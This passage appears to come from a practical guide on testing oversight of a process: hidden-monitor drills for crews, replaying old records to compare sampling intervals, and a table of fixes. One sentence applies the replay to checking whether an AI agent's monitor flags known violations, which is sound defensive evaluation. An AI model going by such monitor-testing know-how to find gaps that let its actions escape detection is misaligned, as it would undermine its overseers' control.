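A drill with the monitor openly switched off for the crew measures what people can catch when they know they are working without its help. The monitor should keep running out of the crew's sight, with someone outside the crew ready to step in if it detects a real violation. The crew should keep its normal workload, and the tester should seed the same kinds of fault as before.

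The comparison with the muted faults helps show why people miss faults. If they miss 70% when they believe the monitor is on and 20% when they know it is off, they can evidently recognise the faults but stop looking when they think the monitor is on. If they miss 70% in both cases, the cause is more likely to be the display, their training or too much other work. Twenty faults in each condition are usually enough to reveal a difference of 50 percentage points, but not one of 10.

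The drill probably shows people at their best, because they know about it and it is short. It can't show how they would perform in the third week of a long breakdown.

### Replaying old records

The sampling interval can be tested without involving the crew at all. The tester takes a detailed record of past operation, keeps only the readings that the proposed schedule would have taken, and counts the excursions that vanish. Suppose a record with one reading a minute contains six excursions in an eight-hour shift:

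| Excursion | Length | Found by readings every 30 minutes | Found by readings every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:12–08:18 | 6 minutes | No | Yes, after 3 minutes |
| 09:25–09:50 | 25 minutes | Yes, after 5 minutes | Yes, after 5 minutes |
| 10:47–10:55 | 8 minutes | No | No |
| 12:05–12:25 | 20 minutes | No | Yes, after 10 minutes |
| 13:50–14:35 | 45 minutes | Yes, after 10 minutes | Yes, after 10 minutes |
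| 15:01–15:13 | 12 minutes | No | No |

When both schedules start on the hour, half-hourly readings miss four of the six excursions and quarter-hourly readings miss two. These counts depend partly on the starting minute, so the tester should repeat the replay with every possible one. On average, half-hourly readings then miss 2.6 excursions and quarter-hourly readings miss 1.3. Readings every 5 minutes miss none.

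The count should also reflect harm. If an excursion does damage only after 15 minutes, the three shortest ones here don't matter much, but the one at 12:05 does. Half-hourly readings miss it. Quarter-hourly readings find it 5 minutes before the damage starts, which is too late if the correction takes 10.

The same method can test a log's format. The tester can replace the per-minute readings with hourly means, or restart the calculation whenever the instrument changes, and see which violations disappear. For an AI agent, the tester can split old records with known violations into the segments the monitor would read, then check whether the monitor still flags those violations.

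A replay gives the best result that a schedule could achieve, because it is based on the assumption that whoever takes a reading recognises a violation. The result also depends on the habits of the people who ran the process at the time. If they ended most excursions within 20 minutes because they were watching closely, the same excursions would last longer under a slower schedule.

### What each result should change

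| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Excursions fall between readings in the replay | Interval: shorten it, or use an instrument that keeps the highest and lowest values |
| Excursions disappear when the replay averages or restarts the readings | Log: keep the extremes and an unbroken series |
| People find faults, but too late | Interval, if they were waiting for the next look; staffing, if they had seen the reading and were busy |
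| People miss muted faults but find them in the drill | Staffing: give one person the watch as their only task, or stop counting the crew as a backup |
| People miss the faults in the drill as well | Staffing and log: reduce other work, retrain, and show each value beside its limit |
| People ignore real alarms | Monitor: reduce false alarms and send each alarm to a named person |
| The monitor misses one kind of fault | Monitor: correct it, or add a check that uses another source of information |
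| The monitor stops and nobody notices | Monitor: add a device that sounds when its signal stops |

If several results are bad and the crew works mainly from a log, the log should be fixed first. Checking more often or adding staff won't help much if the entries don't show the violation. After each change, the tester should run the trial again with new faults, because the crew may remember the old ones.
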